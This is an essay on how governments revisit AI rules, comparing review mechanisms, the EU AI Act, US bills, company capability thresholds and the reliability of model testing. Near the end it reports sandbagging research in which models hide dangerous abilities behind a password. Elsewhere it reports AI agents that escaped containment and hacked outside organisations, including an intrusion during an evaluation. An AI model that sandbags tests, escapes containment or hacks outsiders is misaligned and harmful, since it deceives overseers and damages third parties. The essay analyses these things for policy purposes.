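Officials can know that a judgment about AI is out of date and still leave the rule unchanged. British ministers accepted in February 2024 that regulating AI by its uses was not enough for the most capable models, but almost three years later there was still no law. Governments usually reopen a decision when they have a deadline, or when somebody outside the department can demand an answer.

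| Mechanism | Who can start it | Usual speed | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to keep a law "under review" | The ministers who made it | Any time, or never | The rule stays | British patent law, unchanged since 2022 |
| Dated review clause | The body named in the law | One to five years | The rule stays | First yearly review of the AI Act took almost 22 months |
| Post-implementation review | The department that made the rule | About five years | The rule stays | Often late in Britain |
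| Sunset clause | Nobody needs to | On a fixed date | The rule ends | Britain replaced a surveillance law in 2016 |
| Delegated power | The Commission or a minister | Months | The rule stays | Unused for the AI Act's high-risk list |
| Expert alert | A panel of scientists | Weeks | The rule stays | None announced under the AI Act |
| Incident report | A developer, or the press | Days or weeks | The rule stays | EU questions to two AI companies in 2026 |
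| Court or parliamentary deadline | A claimant, or legislators | On a fixed date | The government breaks the law | New American air standards in 1997 |

With six of the eight mechanisms, the old rule survives if nobody acts, so officials who are busy or unsure can safely do nothing.

### Promises, reviews and expiry dates

In June 2022 the British government promised to keep both patent law and the copyright protection for computer-generated works under review. It has not changed its position on patents, but it reversed its position on that protection in March 2026, in a report that Parliament had forced it to write. The House of Lords had repeatedly sent back a data bill over a dispute about AI training, and the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers nine months to publish the report and an economic assessment. They met the deadline, but the Act only required them to publish,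 so they could drop their preferred policy on AI training without choosing another.

Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, British officials conducting a post-implementation review must ask whether a regulation has met its objectives, whether those objectives are still appropriate, and whether a less onerous rule could achieve them. This helps if a rule demands too much, but the Act does not tell reviewers to ask whether AI has become so capable that the rule demands too little. There is also no regulation to review when ministers decide not to regulate, as they did for AI in 2023.

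A sunset clause puts more pressure on a government because the rule expires if legislators do nothing. In July 2014 the British Parliament passed an emergency law on communications data in four days, set it to expire at the end of 2016, and ordered an independent review of surveillance powers. Parliament passed a much fuller replacement a month before the old law ran out. The risk is that legislators fail to agree and the rule lapses, as happened to several American surveillance powers in March 2020 when the two chambers of Congress could not agree on renewing them.

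Sunset clauses suit rules that restrict the public or give officials unusual powers, but they are riskier for rules that protect people from a technology that is becoming more capable. When a surveillance power lapses, the government loses a tool and people regain some privacy. If a safety duty on AI developers lapsed, the public would lose protection, and a company that disliked the duty would only have to keep legislators from agreeing to renew it.

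### The EU's first yearly review

Each year, the European Commission must consider whether to change the AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Its first review was the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Officials consulted national governments, gathered 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and went through 3,791 incidents in an OECD database that draws mostly on news stories. They picked about 30 per cent of these for closer study.

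They found one possible gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Existing bans on manipulative AI did not apply, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. But negotiators had already agreed on a ban on 7 May, 13 days before the date of the Commission's report, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice from the Portuguese government. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The list of bans has thus changed once, through ordinary legislation, and the review had little to do with it.

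The method made it unlikely that officials would discover an outdated capability assumption. They stopped collecting incidents at the end of May 2025, 354 days before they reported. At METR's latest doubling time of 129 days, the length of task that AI can complete grows in that period by a factor of

2^(354/129) ≈ 6.7.

They also excluded hypothetical incidents and looked only at harm that had happened or was reasonably likely. This is a sensible way to check whether the law deals with known harms. But an AI system may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it to do damage, and a study of past incidents will miss that ability until then.

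Most of the governments that took part saw no need for changes, largely because they had no experience with the rules yet. Nobody could enforce the bans until August 2026, and the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest. If reviewers wait for experience of enforcement, each postponement of the rules also postpones any serious review. The public consultation was weak evidence too, because the European Commission counted respondents who left the relevant question blank as satisfied with the current lists. About a fifth of respondents still asked for additions to the high-risk list or raised doubts about its scope.

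The Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of eight areas, such as education, employment or policing, and be at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce people's overall protection. One government and many respondents were worried about chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. Officials replied that most of these would not fit any listed use, and promised to monitor them. Companion chatbots do not seem to belong to any of the eight areas. Only legislators can add an area, and under the European Commission's *Article 112* the first review of the areas is not due until August 2028.

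By December 2026 the Commission had not used this power or its similar power over the compute threshold. Both powers last for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Legislators set no deadline for responding to a new AI ability, although in the Omnibus they gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt a delegated act sparing manufacturers from certain duties that overlap with product law.

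The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) urged Parliament to leave thresholds, test methods and reporting formats to expert bodies instead of fixing them in an Act. This would make them easier to change. The European experience suggests that the expert body also needs a deadline for either changing the threshold or explaining why it has not.

### Alerts and incidents

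The AI Act also lets outside scientists formally warn the European Commission about a model. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. A simple majority of the panel's members can issue a *qualified alert* if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or classify it as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

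After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. That is very fast compared with the other mechanisms. But under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can also decide to do nothing. An alert also concerns a particular model, so it could bring a dangerous model under the existing rules, but it does not require anyone to reconsider those rules.

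The panel had announced no qualified alert by late November 2026, but it had acted less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the escape had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

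Incidents had prompted the change. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for little more than two months. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted to know more about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. Much of AI safety policy assumes that developers can see what their models are doing.

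An incident gets attention quickly because it has victims and headlines, and the danger is no longer hypothetical. However, someone must first be harmed or nearly harmed. Reporting also depends on companies, and OpenAI did not file the report it owed on the May 2026 incident. So far the incidents have led the EU to ask questions under existing law, but not to propose new rules.

A code of practice, which almost a thousand interested parties helped to draft, gives officials a softer way to update what they expect of companies. Uuk values it because officials can revise it without reopening the law. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

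### Keeping the science up to date

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises for governments the research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition and finished writing it on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored much higher than its earlier models on hard tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio had to add a note about these results before the report's publication in January 2025.

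That October the team began to publish shorter "key updates" between the yearly editions, because AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. The first described capability gains from new training methods and from letting models reason for longer. It also noted that leading developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models would help people make biological weapons. A second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The next full edition followed in February 2026.

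The UK's AI Security Institute takes its own measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about 10 per cent of the time in early 2024 and 50 per cent of the time by 2025. The length of the hacking tasks they could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Figures like these are more useful to a ministry than consultation responses, because the same organisation has tested successive models, including some before their release. They still go out of date, and a trend in hacking is weak evidence of what models can do in medicine or teaching.

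Neither publication obliges a government to decide anything. The international report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helps experts from countries with very different policies to work on it together. The Institute advises ministers but cannot make rules. Even when scientists agree on what AI can do, someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable and who should pay to reduce it. A government may also have reasons for inaction that no test result could remove, such as Britain's fear of losing access to foreign models.

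The EU separates evidence from decisions in much the same way. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and that national governments heard a similar briefing two days later. Neither meeting had to end with a decision about the Act.

British climate law offers a way to connect the two. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament on progress every June, and the government must reply by mid-October. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they must do so publicly. The Omnibus contains a similar duty on a smaller scale. If a national regulator suspects that an AI system that the AI Office supervises breaks the law, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. A similar duty to answer evidence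 about capabilities would add little work, and would at least let others see when a government has decided to do nothing.

### A rule that did change: fine particles

Scholars of regulation studied this problem long before they considered AI. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) used *planned adaptation* to mean programmes that commit in advance to revisiting a rule and also pay for research to improve it. They searched American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that did both. One of their main cases was the limit on airborne particles.

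In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The EPA revised its particle standard in 1987 and then missed the next deadline. The American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal court ordered the EPA to finish. By 1995 two large studies had linked very small particles to early death. In July 1997 the EPA set its first limits on particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, including a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

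Industry groups objected that the researchers had not released their raw data. President Clinton told the EPA to complete another review before it enforced the new limits, and Congress paid for more research. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, commissioned a reanalysis of both studies, which broadly confirmed their results in 2000. The EPA finished its review in 2006, four years late, and almost halved the daily limit. It cut the yearly limit to 12 micrograms in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

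The scheduled review worked because Congress had set a date, outsiders could go to court when the EPA missed it, and the government paid for research on the point in dispute. The AI Act also sets a yearly date for review, but no campaign group has yet tested in court what happens if the Commission is late.

The timetable would be far too slow for AI. The first "five-year" review took ten years and the next took nine. Those delays were tolerable because the particles stayed much the same while scientists learned more about them. AI keeps changing while officials study it, so a slow review may reach a correct conclusion about models that nobody uses any more.

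### Who has to prove what?

A review can happen on time and still change nothing if officials demand more proof than anyone can supply. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is essential but warns that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. It compares today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence, because they decide who may study their models and what to publish. The paper therefore recommends that governments start with rules that reveal risks. Its 15 aims include registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

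In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they are more comfortable with the label "evidence-based". They argue that policy should respond to evidence and help produce it. Governments could encourage developers to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

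Others think that whoever wants to restrict a technology should first prove that it does harm. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to experiment unless there is a compelling case that a new invention will cause serious harm. Part of the reasoning is that the harms of regulation are easy to miss. Newspapers report an AI system that hurts someone, but not a medical product that a small company never built because it could not afford to comply. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that precaution gives no clear guidance when inaction and regulation both carry risks. For example, people may also die if a government delays a useful medical AI system to be safe.

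One objection to the tobacco comparison is that it starts with dangers that turned out to be real. Judging how often early warnings are right also requires looking at false alarms. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. This result helps Casper and colleagues' case, but it comes from a volume sympathetic to precaution and does not show how many warnings of all kinds prove false.

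How much proof a government should need depends on what it plans to do. A ban on a kind of model can destroy a business, so a government should have strong evidence before imposing one. A duty to report incidents or disclose test results burdens companies much less, and a government can repeal it if the reports aren't useful. When only the companies hold the evidence, it is circular to demand proof of harm before imposing even a duty to disclose, and doing so gives them a reason not to look for problems.

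Policies that wait for proof of harm work better when the harm builds up slowly and can be reversed. If AI makes recruitment slightly less fair, officials can collect data for a year and then correct the rule. They may not get that chance if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The Commission applies much the same test to both kinds of danger in its yearly review, looking for demonstrated harm or a risk comparable to those already on the list.

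### The price of frequent changes

The main objection to frequently reopening rules is that companies can no longer predict what the law will require. A developer may spend months preparing and training a model, and a hospital may sign a five-year contract for an AI system. If the rules can change at any time, cautious firms may wait or go elsewhere, and large firms with many lawyers will cope better than small ones. Bertuzzi described the EU's compute threshold as an early test of how the law can adapt while staying predictable.

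European legislators faced this choice in 2026. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or on fixed dates if it had not confirmed this in time. A working paper published by the Council of the European Union said that the fixed dates would make the timetable predictable. Legislators kept only the fixed dates. Without them, the rules might have waited for years. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published just one of the standards for high-risk systems.

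Fixed dates are not always predictable either, because legislators can move them. By the time they postponed the high-risk rules, some companies had presumably already paid to comply. So a law that nobody updates can surprise companies more than one that changes on a regular timetable.

Governments can limit the disruption in several ways. They can give notice, such as the six months in the Commission's proposal. They can publish in advance the range within which a requirement may change. For example, a legislature might let a regulator set the deadline for reporting an incident anywhere between 2 and 15 days, so that a company could prepare for the strictest case. They can also promise a minimum interval between changes.

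Each of these protections adds to the delay. Suppose that a regulator may change a rule only once a year and must give six months' notice. If AI gains an important ability just after one change, the response may take effect 18 months later. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow by a factor of

2^(548/129) ≈ 19

in the meantime. Cutting the notice to three months would reduce this to about 12.

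The notice period can also depend on what a rule requires. A company needs months to redesign a product or retrain a model, but it can usually report an incident or hand over existing test results within days. So a regulator could introduce new disclosure duties quickly and keep the long notice periods for product changes. It would need an emergency power to deal with sudden dangers, and the law could make each emergency rule expire after a few months unless legislators confirmed it.

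Narrow grounds for reopening a decision are another protection. Under the Omnibus, a company that the AI Office is investigating can offer binding commitments to end the case. The Office may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if it gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the facts behind the decision have materially changed. A large jump in the AI system's capabilities could arguably count as such a change, but legislators did not specify how large the jump must be.

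## How would rules that depend on AI's capabilities work?

To help a rule keep up with AI, a government can write into it in advance how it will respond to a new ability. In a *capability-contingent rule*, duties begin, tighten or end when there is evidence that AI has a stated ability. Britain already has one that removes a duty. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how a car drives itself, once regulators have authorised it as able to do so safely and legally. Ministers have missed several target dates for self-driving cars, but the Act still works because it depends on what a car can do rather than on a date. Most proposals for frontier models would instead add duties as models become more dangerous.

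### The parts of such a rule

The table breaks down an imaginary rule about AI systems that can hack.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What must the AI be able to do? | Break into a medium-sized company's network without human help |
| Test | What counts as evidence? | Attempts on 20 simulated networks the developer has never seen |
| Tester | Who runs the test? | A government institute, paid for by a levy on developers |
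| Safety margin | How far below the dangerous level do duties start? | At 2 successes, though officials think the danger starts at about 8 |
| Duty | What must happen next? | The developer protects the model from theft and checks who its customers are |
| Default | What if the result is late or unclear? | The duty applies until there is a clear result |
| Condition for lifting | When does the duty end? | When ordinary security software reliably stops the model's attacks |

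The right safety margin depends on how quickly everyone can react. Suppose that an ability doubles every *d* days, testers check for it every *T* days, and a developer needs *S* days to put safeguards in place. To be safe, the duty should start no higher than

dangerous level ÷ 2^((T + S)/d).

If testers check every three months, safeguards take six months, and the ability doubles every 129 days (METR's latest figure for the length of task AI can complete), the divisor is 2^(273/129), or about 4.3. A regulator who thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 20-hour hacking tasks should therefore act before it can complete 5-hour ones. If the developer has built its safeguards in advance, *S* is zero and the duty can wait until the model can complete tasks of about 12 hours. Preparing early therefore lets a company develop more capable models before the rule affects it. The formula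 assumes steady growth, so a regulator who has seen trends change suddenly would want a wider margin.

The default matters most when testers are short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for pre-release testing that would let developers release their models if the testing ran late. It points out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the federal testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can keep up. Under the opposite default, a slow agency could hold up harmless models for months.

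Legislators easily forget to include a condition for lifting a duty. A capability rule without one has the same fault as a fixed compute threshold, because it still covers a model long after the model's abilities have become ordinary.

### If-then commitments

Rules of this kind are usually called if-then commitments, a name that comes from Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain ability, its developer must have certain safeguards, and will delay the model if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is ensuring that ordinary users cannot easily get that help. METR had promoted similar policies for AI companies in 2023.

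Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year and someone who expects them in 2050 can both agree to a rule that depends on AI's capabilities, because it doesn't assume how fast AI will advance. The rule still has drawbacks for the person who expects slower progress. Testing costs money every year, and a cautious safety margin will sometimes impose duties on a model that was never dangerous.

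Somebody still has to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, distinguishes a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model can do, from a *risk threshold*, which says how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. If 50 people a year attempt one and half of them would use the model, the extra chance of success, *p*, that it may give each user has to satisfy

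50 × ½ × p ≤ 1/10,000,

so *p* can be at most 4 in a million. No test of a model could detect so small an effect, and the number of would-be attackers is itself a guess. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the latter. They also think that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

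So far, companies have mostly made that decision. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Published safety frameworks have since become the common core of American state laws and international rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

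### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had capability thresholds for longer than any government.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Weapons threshold (2025 versions) | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enough help to add substantially to expected harm on a severe scale |
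| AI research threshold (2025 versions) | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | As useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Substantially speeds up AI progress |
| First response to a threshold | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | More testing after early warnings in 2025 |
| Main retreat | Dropped its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did, April 2025 | Made its measures partly conditional on other companies', February 2025 |

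The thresholds changed what companies did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, though it had not confirmed this. As a precaution, it added filters to block such help and made the model harder to steal. OpenAI also acted as a precaution, without proof, when it released ChatGPT agent two months later and when it first treated a model as highly capable at hacking, in February 2026. Google DeepMind had set an early-warning level below each threshold. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for hacking, the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

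The companies were less reliable when a commitment became hard to keep. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would soon apply to the model, so that it no longer covered theft by some kinds of insider. The change may have been reasonable, since few companies can stop a trusted employee with wide access from stealing, but the timing was bad. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of risk.

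The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It replaced the promise with a public roadmap, regular risk reports and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The company argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not acted, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and had joined the company in 2025, publicly defended the change.

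Anthropic's first reason is partly convincing. By late 2025 its models had passed most of its automated tests of AI research, and it relied largely on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the models could not yet replace a junior researcher. But the company's original approach treated unclear results as a reason to act earlier, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Competition explains the retreat better, because a company that pauses alone loses customers and may not make the world any safer, whereas filters and security cost much less. Voluntary commitments therefore seem to work for safeguards that a company can afford even when its rivals do nothing.

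In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole AI industry to slow down. He wants developers to take enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have (Constantin, 2026). He promised evaluators desks, badges, access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and freedom to publish. Evaluators could then test models better, but Anthropic would still decide what happens after a bad result. That same month, 20 organisations and several individuals wrote to the Senate that government should set binding standards because technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

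### Tiers and forecasts in the EU's code

The EU has partly adopted this approach, but it leaves providers to set the thresholds. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks providers of the most capable general-purpose models to define *risk tiers* for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Providers must define each tier by what a model can do, though they may add other factors, and must be able to measure whether a model has reached it. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, so that the provider always has a plan for the next tier.

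The provider also has to say what safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The code's reasons for the margin include tests that miss some of what a model can do, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

The most unusual duty requires a provider to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is in the second tier for hacking might give an 80 per cent chance of passing that tier between October 2026 and June 2027. If it passes in April 2026, officials will know that the company underestimated its progress, and they should rely less on its next forecast.

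AI policies often have a common fault: they assume a pace of AI progress without stating it. Requiring forecasts from the people who know most about a coming model puts their assumptions in writing, so officials can check them later. Officials could also use the forecasts to decide when to hire specialists or start drafting guidance.

However, companies define their own tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary. A developer that wants to avoid attention could set its next tier higher than it ever expects to reach, although the Office can object. Most importantly, the code specifies what a company should do when a model reaches a new tier but gives the Commission no matching duty, so nobody would have to review the law even if every provider passed its highest tier in the same month.

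### Three proposals in Congress

American legislators put forward three major proposals for frontier AI in 2026, none of which is law yet. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and reported that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Progress | What sets off the main duty or power | Who judges the model's abilities? |
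|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; summary of a revised version in November | The developer's size and computing, then its own capability thresholds | The developer, with outside assessors |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A plan to release an advanced model | Officials |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | A serious and immediate danger, or a decision to limit capability growth | Officials |

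The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a capability trigger. Under the July text, the main transparency rules apply to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The company must publish a framework that identifies the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The company chooses the thresholds, though an official could set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which might in time make the thresholds stricter. However, Transformer reports that the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

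Two details of the July text would make the rule weaker as AI improves. First, the official could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, even though the official must take better algorithms into account and these are a reason to lower it. Second, the text treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it. A more capable model will usually have larger benefits, so it could pass with a larger chance of catastrophe.

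The bill handles outdated tests better. Licensed assessors would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and would lose their licences if the technology made those methods obsolete. A new under secretary would make that decision, along with a great deal of other work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill relies heavily on this official, but creates the post in a single line of the definitions and allows 180 days to write most of the rules.

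Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a promise of oversight for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", as Targeted News Service reported. According to Transformer, it would require approval before an advanced model's release. This is a strong power that reverses the usual default, because a model would stay off the market until officials act. But the requirement applies upon release, whatever the model can do, and the result depends on who is in office, since an administration that dislikes regulation could approve everything.

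The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. To set such a limit, officials would have to choose a measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, and every current measure has missed important gains or stopped working at high levels. Unless the final bill names a measure and a rate, this power too would be left to officials' discretion.

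A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is more precise about the ability. It would have federal evaluators test directly whether a frontier model can carry out AI research by itself, and would let them ask developers how much work their AI does without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. As its title suggests, the bill's purpose is to monitor, and it doesn't include the duty that should follow a positive result.

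Discretion is useful because officials can respond to an ability that no legislator thought of and ignore a threshold that turns out to be misguided. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give officials very little discretion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model and could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Anthropic later said it would revise part of the draft. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act by including ways to handle automated AI research and models that escape containment.

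But nothing makes officials with discretion look at the evidence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how American policy shifted in 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had dismissed such risks for months. The change depended on a company choosing to announce what its model could do, and on the news being alarming enough. A better law would combine the two approaches. It would name an ability and require officials to make a decision by a set date once a model has it, but leave them free to decide what to do.

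### Rewriting Britain's patent decision

In 2022 British ministers left patent law unchanged partly because AI could not yet invent, and promised to keep the matter under review. They could have written something like this instead:

> 1. Each year the Intellectual Property Office must test whether an AI system can devise a patentable invention when people supply only the technical problem.
> 2. The Office must take 50 problems from unpublished patent applications, with the applicants' consent. A government laboratory must run the AI systems on secure computers.
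> 3. Patent examiners must judge the answers without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them.
> 4. The Office must publish the result by 30 June. If at least three of the AI systems' answers are patentable, ministers must open a consultation on inventorship within six months and give Parliament a reasoned decision within a year.
> 5. If the Office publishes no result by 30 June, ministers must act as if at least three of those answers were patentable.
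> 6. The duty to test ends when ministers give their decision and resumes three years later.

Unpublished applications are useful because the Office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so the answers are unlikely to be in an AI system's training data. The duty is only to consult and decide because ministers had another reason to wait in 2022, which was to stay in line with other countries. They could give that reason again, but they would have to do so publicly and without relying on an old view of AI.

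The pass mark of three out of 50 includes a safety margin. If ministers want to know when AI can solve 10 per cent of such problems, an AI at that level would score five on average, but it could score lower by chance.

| AI's true success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes | Chance of at least 3 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 57 per cent | 89 per cent |

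With a pass mark of five, the test would miss the ability 43 per cent of the time. A pass mark of three reduces this to 11 per cent but produces many more false alarms. The lower mark is sensible here because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary consultation. If passing led to a ban on a product, ministers would do better to pay for a larger test.

Several parts of the draft are still vague. An inventor's insight sometimes lies in seeing what the problem is, so describing the problem to an AI system can give away much of the answer. The Office would need a rule about how much the description can reveal. The draft also does not say how many attempts the system gets. If it produces 1,000 designs and a scientist picks the good one, the scientist may have contributed to the invention.

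Examiners could not judge every answer on paper. Nobody knows whether a new protein binds to its target until a laboratory makes and tests it, so the Office would have to pay for experiments or leave out much of biology and chemistry. If it left them out, it could miss the fields where AI first succeeds. The standard may also change. If specialists routinely use AI, more of what AI produces will count as obvious, so AI's score could fall even as it got better at inventing.

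The draft doesn't specify which AI systems to test. Public models are the easiest to obtain, but companies keep stronger ones for themselves, and a British laboratory has no right to demand them. Ministers would have to accept tests of models that are some months behind the best ones, or ask Parliament for a power to demand the stronger models, which would go well beyond patent law.

### Can anyone trust the tests?

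A model may score low because of the testers' tools rather than its own limits. A rule can allow for this by giving testers time to improve the model's performance, including by training it further, and by treating an unclear result as a sign that the model has the capability. Anthropic and OpenAI handled their first weapons thresholds this way. This means some harmless models carry unnecessary safeguards, which is easier to justify when the safeguard is a filter on questions about weapons than when it is a ban.

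Developers may also cheat, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars' software recognised the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. AI developers could do something similar. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the user typed a password, while performing normally on harmless questions.

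The rule determines whether developers have a reason to cheat for a higher or a lower test score. A developer will want a low score if an ability brings duties, but a high one if it brings permission to operate, as with a self-driving car. The developer of a general-purpose model often wants customers to think its model is brilliant but also wants a low score from the regulator, so regulators should compare its test results with its advertising.

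Testers have some defences against hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on a few good examples often recovered an ability that a password had hidden. Testers therefore need permission to retrain the model, which ordinary customers do not always have. Testers can also compare the model they were given with the one that customers or the company's own staff use, much as university researchers helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Protecting whistleblowers helps too, because hiding an ability usually takes several people. None of these measures would reliably catch a model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone telling it to.

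### What if AI crosses the threshold first?

A model may do harm before anyone has measured what it can do. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its agent was responsible, and that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during an evaluation (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A rule that applies only after a pre-release test would have come too late, because the test led to the harm.

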